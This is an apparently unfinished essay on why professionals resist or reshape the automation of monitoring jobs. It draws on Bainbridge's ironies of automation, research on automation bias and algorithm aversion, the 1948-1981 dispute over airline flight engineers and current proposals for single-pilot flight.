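# Why professionals resist or reshape the automation of monitoring work, and what this implies for AI developers

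## What monitoring jobs are and why their holders object to automation

A monitoring job consists mainly of watching a process, judging whether it is going wrong and intervening when it is. Control-room operators in chemical plants, air traffic controllers and social media moderators do this work, as did the flight engineers who watched the engines on older airliners. Engineers have been automating parts of such jobs for decades, and the people who held them have often objected. AI companies are now automating parts of how they review their own products and code and how they supervise AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor or a browser.

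A driving instructor, for example, sits beside a learner, watches the road and the learner, and has a second brake pedal that goes unused for most of the lesson.

"Automating" this job could mean at least three things, which people often confuse. First, a machine may do the task being watched, as when the car drives itself and the instructor watches the car instead of a learner. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person watches the machine and can take over. Second, a machine may do the watching. The learner still drives, but a sensor detects obstacles and triggers the brake, so the instructor has less to do or nothing at all. Third, a machine may watch the professional, as when a camera records how often the instructor glances at a phone and the driving school gets a score.

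Self-driving creates a new monitoring role for the driving instructor in the passenger seat, the automatic brake takes over part of an existing one, and the camera leaves the job as it was but adds supervision. All three can arrive in the same car on the same day, and an instructor may welcome the brake even if they hate the camera.

### Why people object, and what they do about it

Some people object because they stand to lose their job or the status it gave them. In *The System of Professions*, a comparative history of professions in England, France and America, the sociologist Andrew Abbott treats professions as rivals for work. Each defends its jurisdiction, a recognised claim to perform and judge certain work. A contest can start when technical change weakens that claim. It may end with one occupation taking over another's work, as happened between psychotherapists and clergy, or with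 a negotiated division, as between lawyers and accountants. Abbott counts an occupation as a profession only if it can abstract its knowledge and apply it to new problems and kinds of work. That condition is hard for many monitoring jobs to meet, because someone whose expertise is one particular panel of gauges has little knowledge to use elsewhere when the panel is removed.

People may also object because they know of failures that the designers missed, since operators are present when the machine malfunctions and designers mostly aren't. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, though she added that people with data on this were reluctant to publish it because the figures were hard to interpret.

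Professionals also object to being held accountable for decisions they don't control. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The radiologists and other doctors still made the final decisions and answered for them, but the bankers had to explain to customers why an automated underwriting system had approved or refused their loans. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry". Sixteen interviews can't establish how common the problem is, but they do show that the complaint is about how an employer arranges work around a machine, so a more accurate machine would not resolve it.

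Workers also object to deskilling, which is the loss of skill, or of the need for it, because a machine does the practised part of the work. Skill lets them step in safely and earns them respect. Bainbridge observed that deskilled workers sometimes insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the job no longer justifies.

Last, people dislike being watched. A log of every intervention is as useful to a manager looking for someone to discipline as it is to a safety department.

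People usually object for several of these reasons at once. Safety is the most respectable, so people probably lead with it in public even when pay or pride matters more to them. That is a reason to check the safety claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

People's responses vary as much as their objections. They may refuse the machine, or bargain over it, trading consent for pay, staffing or limits on how managers use the data. They may press for a redesign. They may accept the machine's installation but then leave it switched off or ignore it, which is called disuse. Or they may adopt it, sometimes gladly. Disuse is the easiest of these for managers to miss, because the company has officially automated the work. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process back to manual.

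### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper, which deals mainly with process plants, begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and inefficient and therefore automates everything he can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine in case one of those tasks arises.

Suppose an operator has to take over from an automatic controller. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects, and makes the output swing around the target. Manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent long enough monitoring an automatic controller may handle the plant like a beginner. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions,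 so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average.

Knowledge fades in much the same way. People easily retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. Operators also need short-term knowledge of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone just summoned by an alarm has not had that time. She also reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of their first monitors, who were former manual operators, and that their successors would have no way to acquire those skills.

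Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, going back to Mackworth in 1950, showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. The classic remedy is to make operators write down the readings, but it works poorly because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

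The last step of Bainbridge's argument bears most on AI. She called monitoring the computer's decisions an impossible task for the operator. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more variables into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company also thinks human judgement inadequate for the task, it is unclear whose decision should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

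She did offer remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was not possible, practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can recover. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

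Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, built on other people's laboratory studies. It doesn't compare accident rates before and after automation, so it doesn't show that plants were safer under manual control. Bainbridge cited work in which manual control was better for a single control loop, but an autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator. Her narrower point holds up well: an employer who keeps a person as the backup has to pay for that person's practice, or the backup is only nominal. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) examined case studies from three technology-dependent domains to identify where the ironies persisted.

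### Disuse and automation bias

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its usual terms for errors in using automation. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and misuse is relying on it too much. They added "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Bainbridge's designer is a fair example of abuse.

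They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse and traced them to a mistake about base rates. Suppose a dangerous fault is present in one check out of 10,000, and an alarm detects 99% of faults and sounds wrongly in only 1% of healthy checks. Over 10,000 checks, the alarm will sound about once for a real fault and about 100 times for nothing. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to its record, but will sooner or later ignore a real warning. Warnings that the operator judges unnecessary are called nuisance alerts, and a detector that performs extremely well in bench tests can still produce a great many of them.

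The opposite danger is automation bias, in which people follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. One of its examples is the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Officials chose to believe that hundreds of people were stealing rather than that the software was at fault. Another example is the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

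That crash involved both overreliance and disuse, because the driver trusted the automation that steered but disregarded the automation that warned him. A company that worries only about disuse and presses its staff to follow the machine can create automation bias, and may not find out until the machine is wrong about something important.

### Two experiments on accepting a machine's advice

Both tendencies are easier to study when researchers control what people see. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether being watched changes how people use AI advice. He hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them $10 for a half-hour job. One later withdrew their data. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After answering, the worker saw an AI recommendation and, if it differed, could keep the first answer or switch. Almog told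 the workers, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time. He also told them that a personnel specialist would score their work and that 30% of them would get a second job at double pay.

A third of the workers learned that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The rest learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose reliance was private did so on 30.5% of images, compared with 26.2% for those whose reliance was visible. Final accuracy was 79.1% in the private group and 76.4% in the visible group. The visible group took about two seconds longer over their first answers, but those answers were no better, and the group did not become more selective about when to trust the AI. Almog found that the loss in accuracy was close to what would have happened if the private group had overridden the AI at random slightly more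 often.

He describes the choice with a small model in which *p* is the worker's confidence in their own answer and *κ* is the chance that the AI is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever *p* ≤ *κ*. If the worker expects the evaluator to mark down reliance on AI, and that penalty is worth *λ* in units of accuracy, the worker switches only when *p* ≤ *κ* − *λ*. With *κ* at 0.85 and an assumed *λ* of 0.10, a worker who is 80% sure keeps their own answer even though they think the AI's is more likely to be right.

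The instructions had told everyone that the specialist would judge only their expected accuracy on this same task, so they had little reason to fear a penalty. Half of the visible group also heard that the specialist had received assurances about their track record, but this made no detectable difference. When asked afterwards which trait they wanted their public feedback to stress, 25.8% of the visible group chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% of the private group. That result is weaker than it looks, because Almog had just reminded the visible group that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers.

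The fear had some basis, though. When rehired workers rated one another's records and could earn money by picking accurate partners, they penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

The participants were freelancers on a short labelling job, and nobody's profession was at stake. The experiment also tested only one kind of observation, in which an evaluator can see how much a person relies on automated advice. Still, it suggests that an employer who logs how staff respond to such advice, perhaps to encourage its use, may cause them to use it less.

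In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; in print in *Management Science*, 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people are more willing to use a statistical model when they have some control over its forecasts. "Algorithm aversion" is the reluctance to use a model after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it makes fewer than people do. In the first study, 288 people at a university laboratory predicted the test percentiles of 20 real high-school students, with a bonus for accuracy. They could use a model and were told that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model for all 20 students or none, 32% chose it. This rose to 73% when they could overrule it on 10 students, and to 76% when they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

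The second study, with 816 people recruited online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. When no adjustment was allowed, 47% chose the model. That rose to 71% with a limit of 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. People wanted some control, but the amount seemed to matter little to them.

In a third study people used one method for ten forecasts, saw how they had done, and then picked a method for ten more.

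| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjustable by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, freely adjustable | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts | 24.50 |

People chose their own method, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the people who chose each one. Still, accuracy fell measurably with a large allowance for human judgement but not with a small one.

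Giving people only slight control in order to win their acceptance of the machine might be fine in this task, since participants had no information that the model lacked. But a pilot or a plant operator often does have such information, and Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits may not help in such cases. They also did not test professional forecasters, and said that such research would be especially informative. So when professionals win a redesign, it matters whether they can stop the machine when it is wrong or only feel that they can.

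People do not inherently distrust machines. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) contrasts the literature on aversion with the many people who already rely on algorithms for directions, films and dates. Earlier work by Dietvorst's group supports this, since most participants chose the algorithm before seeing it perform and turned away from it after watching it err. People in monitoring roles have usually watched the machine err, and doing so may be part of their job.

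### When an objection counts as warranted

An objection counts as warranted if later accidents, trials or use bore it out, whether or not the objector had something to gain. A union that wants to save jobs may still be right that a machine is dangerous. The same test can work for pilots, machinists and software engineers, as long as we first establish exactly what they predicted. Job losses and crashes, for example, are separate predictions, and one can come true without the other.

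The test is less useful for objections that succeeded. If nobody built the machine, there may be no later record to check the objection against. If the objectors won a redesign, a good safety record afterwards is equally consistent with the original design having been safe and with the changes having made it safe. In either case, nobody knows whether the objection was right unless someone ran a trial or another country or company went ahead with the original version.

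## The flight engineer, 1948 to 1981

The flight engineer sat in the cockpit's third seat and watched the engines and other systems so that the two pilots could concentrate on flying. The dispute over this job is unusual because, from the mid-1960s, American airlines flew some jets with two people in the cockpit and others with three. Meanwhile, pilots, engineers, airlines and manufacturers argued about which was safer. They called the question crew complement, meaning the number and kind of crew members a cockpit requires.

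### How the third seat came about

The first flight engineers were mechanics. Nick Komons, the historian of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traced the job's history in a two-part article for the agency's staff magazine, FAA World (1981). Pan American put a mechanic on its Fokker aircraft in Latin America in 1933 because the airfields there had few maintenance facilities. He repaired the aircraft on the ground and certified it fit to fly. On the airline's later Boeing 314 flying boats, he could also reach the engines in flight. TWA changed the job in 1940, when it put an engineer on the Boeing 307 Stratoliner mainly to take over manual tasks from the pilots. By 1961 engineers were monitoring instruments and no longer servicing engines.

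After the Second World War, airlines brought in large four-engine propeller aircraft, and pilots complained that two people could not manage the cockpits. They counted 188 items that needed their attention in the two-engine DC-3, 343 in the DC-4 and 445 in the DC-6. The Lockheed Constellation had 629, but Lockheed had given 395 of them to a flight engineer with his own panel, leaving 234 for the pilots. The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), wanted other manufacturers to do the same.

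A series of fatal crashes in the first half of 1947 helped the pilots' case. President Truman appointed a board of inquiry. It recommended that the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which then wrote the air safety rules, consider an extra crew member on four-engine airliners. The airlines objected that automatic carburetion and better gauges had made the pilots' work easier, but in April 1948 the CAB required a flight engineer on every four-engine airliner with a maximum takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds.

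Komons called this rule arbitrary, with good reason. Pilots' workload depends on cockpit design, not the aircraft's weight. The lack of a flight engineer had not caused any of the 1947 accidents. Most of them had involved the DC-4, which at 73,000 pounds fell below the threshold, probably because the CAB wanted to limit the cost to airlines. The rule therefore affected only three aircraft: the Constellation, which already had an engineer; the Boeing 377, which had not yet entered service; and the DC-6.

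American Airlines asked the CAB to exempt the DC-6 from the rule requiring a flight engineer. The aircraft had no engineer's station, so the engineer would have to sit on a folding seat between the pilots, out of reach of any dial or switch. The CAB replied that he would be useful as an extra pair of eyes, though it had required an engineer for a different reason. When it reaffirmed the rule in October 1948, it argued that an engineer would take over burdensome mechanical duties while the pilots flew on instruments or followed complicated traffic procedures. *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (Cole, Wallen and Whiting, 1958) quoted that reasoning ten years later, in an investigation of a labour dispute at Eastern Air Lines. It added that the requirement had come about largely through the pilots' efforts, against strong opposition from the airlines.

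### Two unions and one seat

The CAB did not specify what the engineer should do, or whether he should be a mechanic or a pilot. Eight airlines chose mechanics, four chose pilots and United used both. ALPA refused to admit flight engineers as direct members, and in December 1948 the American Federation of Labor chartered a separate union for them, the Flight Engineers' International Association (FEIA). At most airlines, the cockpit crew now belonged to two crafts and two unions.

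Delta had foreseen this and used only pilots as flight engineers, for whom the job was the first step towards becoming a captain. Its president, C. E. Woolman, told his staff never to "put a board on a man's head", meaning that a mechanic in that seat would watch younger men be promoted past him.

At airlines that employed mechanics as flight engineers, the mechanics and pilots fought for years. At three of these airlines, the right to represent the engineers changed hands seven times in a decade. In 1955 United decided that new flight engineers must also be qualified pilots. FEIA struck for 51 days, and United broke the strike by putting ALPA members in the engineers' seats. One pilot recalled an airline where chalk marks on the cockpit floor showed which craft was responsible for which area.

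Jets made the flight engineer's seat more valuable. A Boeing 707 or DC-8 could do the work of three DC-7s or five DC-6s without needing more pilots in the cockpit, so pilots feared for their jobs. In 1956 ALPA opened its membership to flight engineers and resolved that only pilots should fill the cockpit seats of turbine-powered aircraft.

At Eastern, Cole and colleagues heard what Abbott would call a contest over jurisdiction. FEIA wanted every engineer to hold a mechanic's licence, because a trained mechanic could do preventive maintenance that a pilot could not. ALPA wanted every engineer to be a pilot, because jets would need closer coordination in the cockpit and less mechanical work in flight. Both demands went beyond the CAB's minimum, and each union asked for the qualification its own members had. FEIA also wanted Eastern to keep engineers on board even if the CAB dropped its requirement.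 Eastern tried to stay neutral, but it offered evidence that crews with mechanics had produced no better results on its piston aircraft than all-pilot crews.

American Airlines gave the third seat on its jets to the mechanics, then avoided a pilots' strike by agreeing to carry a third pilot as well. This fourth crew member sat in the observer's seat on full pay with no meaningful duties, and was nicknamed the "featherbird". Other airlines followed. Removing the fourth crew member took nearly six years of labour conflict, including a strike in 1961 and a commission appointed by President Kennedy and led by Nathan Feinsinger. Members of ALPA, the pilots' union, crossed the engineers' picket lines and took their places in the cockpit. By the end of the conflict, ALPA firmly controlled the third seat at all but four US airlines.

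Automation had weakened the engineers' claim to the seat by leaving a mechanic less to do in flight. But the seat still existed, and pilots replaced most of the mechanics in it.

### Jets designed for two

In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight rule with a standard based on workload, judged separately for each new type of aircraft. By then manufacturers could automate most of the engineer's duties or hand them safely to the pilots, and the FAA soon certified two small jets, the BAC-111 and the DC-9, for crews of two. ALPA responded in 1966 with Article XX of its constitution, which demanded three pilots on future jets. Komons explained in his second instalment in FAA World (October 1981) that the immediate target was the Boeing 737, which the FAA certified for two pilots in December 1967.

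Labour arbitrators put a third pilot on the 737 at six airlines. He had to use a folding seat reserved for FAA inspectors, who could turn up unannounced, so the airlines could not give him essential duties. Aloha persuaded an arbitrator to remove him. Piedmont's pilots gave him up in exchange for higher pay and shorter hours, Frontier struck a similar bargain, and Wien went through a 21-month strike. By then, only United and Western still had a third pilot on the 737. Piedmont's bargain is some evidence against the claim that safety required a third pilot, although workers do sometimes accept more danger for more money.

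ALPA was not united either. In 1974 its executive board wanted a third pilot on a lengthened DC-9, but its board of directors, led by pilots who flew the DC-9 in two-pilot crews, overruled it. But at the same meeting, the directors demanded three pilots on every jet certified from 1975 onwards, including lengthened versions of existing types. That policy covered the Boeing 757 and 767 and the DC-9-80, a still longer DC-9 with digital flight guidance.

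The airlines wanted these aircraft because they burned less fuel, and fuel prices had risen 55% between 1979 and 1980. Each aircraft needed four crews, so by one estimate a third pilot in each crew could cost as much as $200,000 a year per aircraft. A third seat also meant more jobs for pilots.

While the FAA was considering the DC-9-80, ALPA accused the agency of making deals with manufacturers behind closed doors and asked to take part in the certification process. The FAA refused, saying that open proceedings would expose the manufacturers' commercial secrets, and in August 1980 it certified the aircraft for two pilots. ALPA later threatened a one-day national stoppage for 2 March 1981. To prevent it, the new Reagan administration promised an independent review, and ALPA's president, J. J. O'Donnell, pledged in advance to accept the result.

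### The President's Task Force

President Reagan gave the review to John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the Air Force. They had 120 days to decide whether two-person crews could safely fly the new generation of jets, and whether certifying those jets was consistent with the government's legal duty to promote flight safety. They held 10 days of public hearings, rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights and borrowed specialists from NASA and the Air Force. The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) set out their findings on 2 July.

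ALPA and FEIA were now on the same side. Most advocates of three-person crews argued that a third person added a margin of safety, not that two-person crews were unsafe. They said that pilots sometimes had as much work as they could handle, that automated systems failed more often than manufacturers admitted, and that crowded skies required another person to watch for traffic. A third person could also deal with interruptions from the cabin or take over if a pilot collapsed. ALPA conceded that if these conditions improved, the third person might one day become unnecessary.

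The manufacturers, the airlines and many pilots replied that jets with two pilots already had a good safety record. They thought a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others, and that it was better to keep interruptions out of the cockpit than to hire someone to handle them.

McLucas and his colleagues rejected the idea that either side was arguing only from self-interest. They reasoned that unnecessary crew members could ruin the airlines that employed the pilots, while removing necessary ones would cause crashes, scare off passengers and endanger the executives' own families. This is a fair argument against the cruder accusations, but it only shows that neither side would want to be badly wrong. Money can still influence people's judgement when the difference in safety is small and uncertain. Komons, who worked for an agency that was itself a party to the dispute,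 quoted Homer Mouden of the Flight Safety Foundation, who believed that ALPA sincerely saw a safety issue and was also trying to protect jobs. That seems about right to me for most such disputes, and the evidence fits it here.

The Task Force also noticed that pilots who had long flown in crews of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those who flew in crews of two tended to think they were. Pilots were supposed to contribute their cockpit experience to the argument, but their judgement was evidently based partly on habit.

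### What the accident record could show

Each side had brought its own accident studies, and McLucas and colleagues found faults in all the important ones. The FAA had excluded accidents that could not have involved the crew, then compared five types of aircraft and found significantly fewer accidents per departure with crews of two. When the Task Force reapplied the FAA's criteria, it excluded another 50 accidents, and the rate for crews of two was slightly, but not significantly, higher than for crews of three.

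Boeing claimed that two-person crews had a better record worldwide. The Task Force accepted Boeing's data but not its conclusion. In many of the accidents Boeing counted against the crew, only the person at the controls had time to act, or the captain already had all the information a third person could have given him.

ALPA objected that Boeing's three-person group included wide-body jets, which had higher accident rates. ALPA then added propeller-driven aircraft to the two-person group, which made that group look worse. An older study by ALPA and United had found that the third pilot on a 737 spotted more traffic than the other two. The Task Force gave this finding little weight because everyone in the cockpit had an interest in the outcome.

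The Task Force therefore assembled its own data on 230 accidents involving American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971 to 1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
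| Crew-related, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, meaning too large to be easily explained by chance. Most of that difference came from the Boeing 747, whose accidents were mainly injuries in turbulence.

The last row points the other way from the rest because crews of two flew shorter flights. Dividing one set of rates by the other gives an average flight of about 0.9 hours with a crew of two and 1.8 hours with a crew of three. Counting by the hour therefore makes crews of two look about twice as bad, relative to crews of three, as counting by departure. The Task Force preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports. That is reasonable, but the answer could depend heavily on this choice, which neither side mentioned in its slogans.

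The third crew member was meant to help prevent mid-air collisions by watching for other aircraft, but collisions were too rare to show whether this worked. The Task Force found 12 between 1967 and 1979. Five involved crews of two and six involved crews of three. The other involved a DC-9 with an extra captain in the cockpit, so it belonged to neither group. When the Task Force counted only collisions that the crew could conceivably have avoided, the rates were 0.220 per million departures for crews of two and 0.207 for crews of three.

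The unions' best evidence came from voluntary incident reports. ALPA had found that crews of two reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than crews of three, and the Task Force got a similar result. The Task Force also found that when crews of three reported a near-collision they had noticed in time to take evasive action, the third crew member had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. But nobody verified these reports, and the Task Force often had to infer the crew size from the narrative. It also pointed out that the difference in altitude errors did not appear in accident or violation rates. This rebuttal is weaker than it sounds, because accidents are so rare that a real increase in errors might not affect the accident rate for years.

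A separate set of reports showed 15.09 near-collisions per million departures for crews of two and 25.17 for crews of three. These reports were also voluntary, and the gap almost disappeared when the Task Force calculated the rates per hour.

McLucas and colleagues concluded that the two safety records were statistically indistinguishable, and that crews of two were "therefore" at least as safe. The second claim does not follow from the first. With 74 crew-related accidents divided between two groups of quite different aircraft, only a large difference would have been detectable. The data made it unlikely that removing the third person was a disaster, but could not rule out the modest extra margin of safety that ALPA claimed for a third person.

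### Workload and the automated cockpit

Testing the same aircraft with both crew sizes might have been a better approach. ALPA and FEIA asked for this, using simulators that reproduced whole flights with traffic, weather and equipment failures. The Task Force encouraged more use of simulators but rejected the comparison, so it never took place. The Task Force thought that training, personality and cockpit design would affect performance too much for anyone to isolate the effect of crew size.

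Douglas, the manufacturer of the DC-9-80, had instead listed the pilots' tasks and how long each one took. The company conceded that this method left out mental work. Douglas and FAA pilots also flew the aircraft on a simulated airline schedule for three days at a time, with long duty hours, late changes of approach and staged emergencies. They all agreed that two people could operate it safely. ALPA read the pilots' daily logs and found numerous errors, even though the pilots had rated their workload as low. It asked how many errors they would make when their workload was high.

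ALPA's own measurements were worse. ALPA counted the duties in operating manuals and checklists and found more work for each pilot in a crew of two, but many of those duties fell before takeoff or after landing, when the crew was not pressed for time. The counts also left out how quickly tasks arrived and how hard they were, as did the pilots' counts of cockpit items in the 1940s.

The Task Force concluded that the opinions of test pilots, FAA pilots and airline pilots might be the best way to assess workload, although it had also found that pilots favoured the crew size they knew. It had no better method to recommend, but it called for improved rating methods alongside objective measures.

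The new flight guidance system on the DC-9-80 used two computers, each able to control the whole system. Two airline pilots testified that the system reduced their workload but still needed monitoring. The Task Force concluded that it had changed how many tasks the pilots had, but not what kind. ALPA expected the 757 and 767 to go further and replace physical work with mental work, which the usual tests did not measure. The Task Force agreed that the pilot's role would probably change significantly over the next 20 years and recommended research, but saw no reason to delay certification. Bainbridge's warning about people who mostly monitor machines appeared two years later.

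ALPA argued that newer systems failed more often. In one comparison using its method, the newer CF-6 engine shut down twice as often in 1976 as the older JT8. But the CF-6 was then in its third full year of service, while the JT8 had been flying for 13 years. When the engines were compared at the same age, the CF-6 shut down less often in all but one of its first eight years.

The pilots' stronger complaint was that airlines were allowed to fly an aircraft with certain items out of order, and those items could include the automation that had justified removing the third crew member. The pilots knew this from daily work, and the Task Force accepted that future certification should test combinations of failures.

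The evidence on sudden illness was less helpful to the unions. The Task Force counted 59 cases between 1971 and 1980 in which a crew member became incapacitated in flight, 49 of them in crews of three. Larger crews have more people who can fall ill. None of the known cases had led to a fatal accident, and the Task Force trusted training more than an extra crew member.

### Why the union accepted the verdict

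The Task Force found unanimously that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and that the FAA had certified it properly. It judged that the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 could "potentially" be safe with a crew of two, subject to certification, and that a third crew member would not be justified on safety grounds.

ALPA failed to keep the flight engineer's seat, but the Task Force accepted several of its criticisms of the process. It recommended better workload ratings, formal guidelines on the effects of weather and air traffic, and the use of airline pilots on FAA certification teams. It also urged the government to introduce collision-avoidance equipment quickly and to keep non-essential conversation and messages out of the cockpit, and made some recommendations on recorders and incident reports. The FAA met a small part of ALPA's request for openness by planning to publish the basis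 for certifying each new design, starting with the 757 and 767, so that outsiders could comment.

ALPA's leaders accepted the verdict, as they had promised. Komons was surprised that the members went along so readily, especially at United, where pilots had led the opposition. On 13 August 1981, six weeks after the report, United's pilots ratified a contract that let the airline fly the 737 with two people. Congress had deregulated the industry, and United now had to compete with airlines that did not pay for a third pilot. T. P. Austin, an official of the United pilots' union, said the extra pilot had put them "in a very unfavorable competitive position". FAA World therefore gives economics much of the credit for the settlement, and the timing supports this.

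The same contract cleared the way for a two-pilot 767. Boeing had planned to certify the aircraft in July 1982 with a crew of three and in February 1983 with a crew of two. ALPA's Article XX was an obstacle to the smaller crew, but the union's executive board waived it at the request of United's pilots, who agreed to fly the 767 with whichever crew size the FAA approved. The aircraft entered airline service with two pilots.

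### The later record

Flight Safety Foundation (1989) counted 39 two-crew commercial jets at 10 airlines in 1965 and 2,457 at 227 airlines by the end of 1983. It expected future aircraft to have a minimum crew of two pilots for economic reasons. These figures show that airlines and regulators accepted two-pilot crews, but they do not measure accident rates. Airlines had an obvious financial reason to prefer two pilots even if a third would have prevented the occasional accident.

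The stronger prediction, that two people could not manage a modern jet, was clearly wrong. Most of ALPA's side were not making it by 1981, although pilots had said much the same about four-engine aircraft in the 1940s. The claim that three would be somewhat safer than two is harder to test, because the comparison group disappeared as new designs dropped the engineer's seat. Collision-avoidance systems and other improvements also addressed some of the dangers that ALPA had wanted the third person to watch for, so a good record after 1981 cannot show how two pilots would have fared without those improvements. ALPA no longer campaigns for the third seat and now opposes proposals to reduce the crew from two pilots to one.

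## The second pilot and the proposal for single-pilot flight

Two pilots became the normal crew of an airliner after the flight engineer's job was eliminated. Aircraft manufacturers now want regulators to let one pilot fly alone for part of a flight, and perhaps eventually for all of it. ALPA accepted the loss of the flight engineer in 1981 but is fighting to keep the second pilot.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, has considered two proposals. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), both pilots are in the cockpit for takeoff and landing, but one rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. Automation would have to reduce the lone pilot's workload, detect if that pilot collapsed, and keep the aircraft stable until the resting pilot took over. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), there is only one pilot for the whole flight, with no second pilot aboard to take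 over.

Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, considered what could replace the second pilot for a whole flight. An airline could train a flight attendant as a backup, but would have to keep that person's skills current. It could give each aircraft its own co-pilot on the ground, but that would save nothing. It would be cheaper to have one ground operator supervise several flights and help whichever one is in trouble. This depends on a radio link that nobody can jam, and on an operator who may go from boredom to overload within moments.

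The remaining option is automation. If the pilot collapsed while the aircraft was near the ground, the aircraft would have to take over almost at once, choose an airport and land. Rutten and colleagues concluded that the aircraft would therefore need to be able to fly itself, leaving the pilot mainly to monitor it and make decisions when something unforeseen happened. That role is very close to the job Bainbridge warned about in 1983.

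Some small business jets and turboprops already fly with one pilot. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people can die in a crash, so experience with these planes doesn't transfer easily to airliners.

### Cost, crew supply and rest

Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to examine whether single-pilot airline flights were feasible, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on a plan for long-haul flights with one pilot in the cockpit most of the time, which they hoped to introduce by 2025. Supporters argue that little happens during the cruise and that pilots are expensive and in short supply. They also see the change as the next step in a long trend toward smaller crews, since a 1950s cockpit might have also held a navigator, a radio operator and an engineer.

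Manufacturers also cite how much their aircraft can already do. In a 2022 series opposing single-pilot flight, ALPA acknowledged that Airbus had completed six A350 test flights, each with five automated takeoffs and landings. Those tests show that automation can handle routine parts of a flight, which was never the main point in dispute.

In a statement quoted by Travel Tomorrow, Airbus emphasized rest, promising pilots "a better balance between working and resting time" on long flights. This is a real benefit on flights that now have only two pilots. Current European guidance lets one of them nap for up to 45 minutes, whereas under the proposal one could rest during the other's solo shift of about two and a half hours.

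But the savings would come from flights that now carry more than two pilots. Aviación al Día's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Flying by 2030* (2023) reports an EASA official as saying that long-haul crews of three or four could eventually fall to two. When a crew of four keeps two pilots in the cockpit, each pilot has about half the cruise off. Two pilots who took turns flying alone would get the same amount of rest, but the airline would need half as many pilots.

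### The European study and the arguments of 1981

EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, which worked with its German counterpart DLR and the company Deep Blue. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined how about 25 situations, from a routine handover to a fire, would change if one pilot were resting. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One, in an A320 simulator, covered sleep, fatigue and boredom. The other, which Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) describe in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested workload and decision-making in normal flight and during failures.

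Many of the pilots' arguments repeat those of 1981, but the evidence for some of them is now much stronger.

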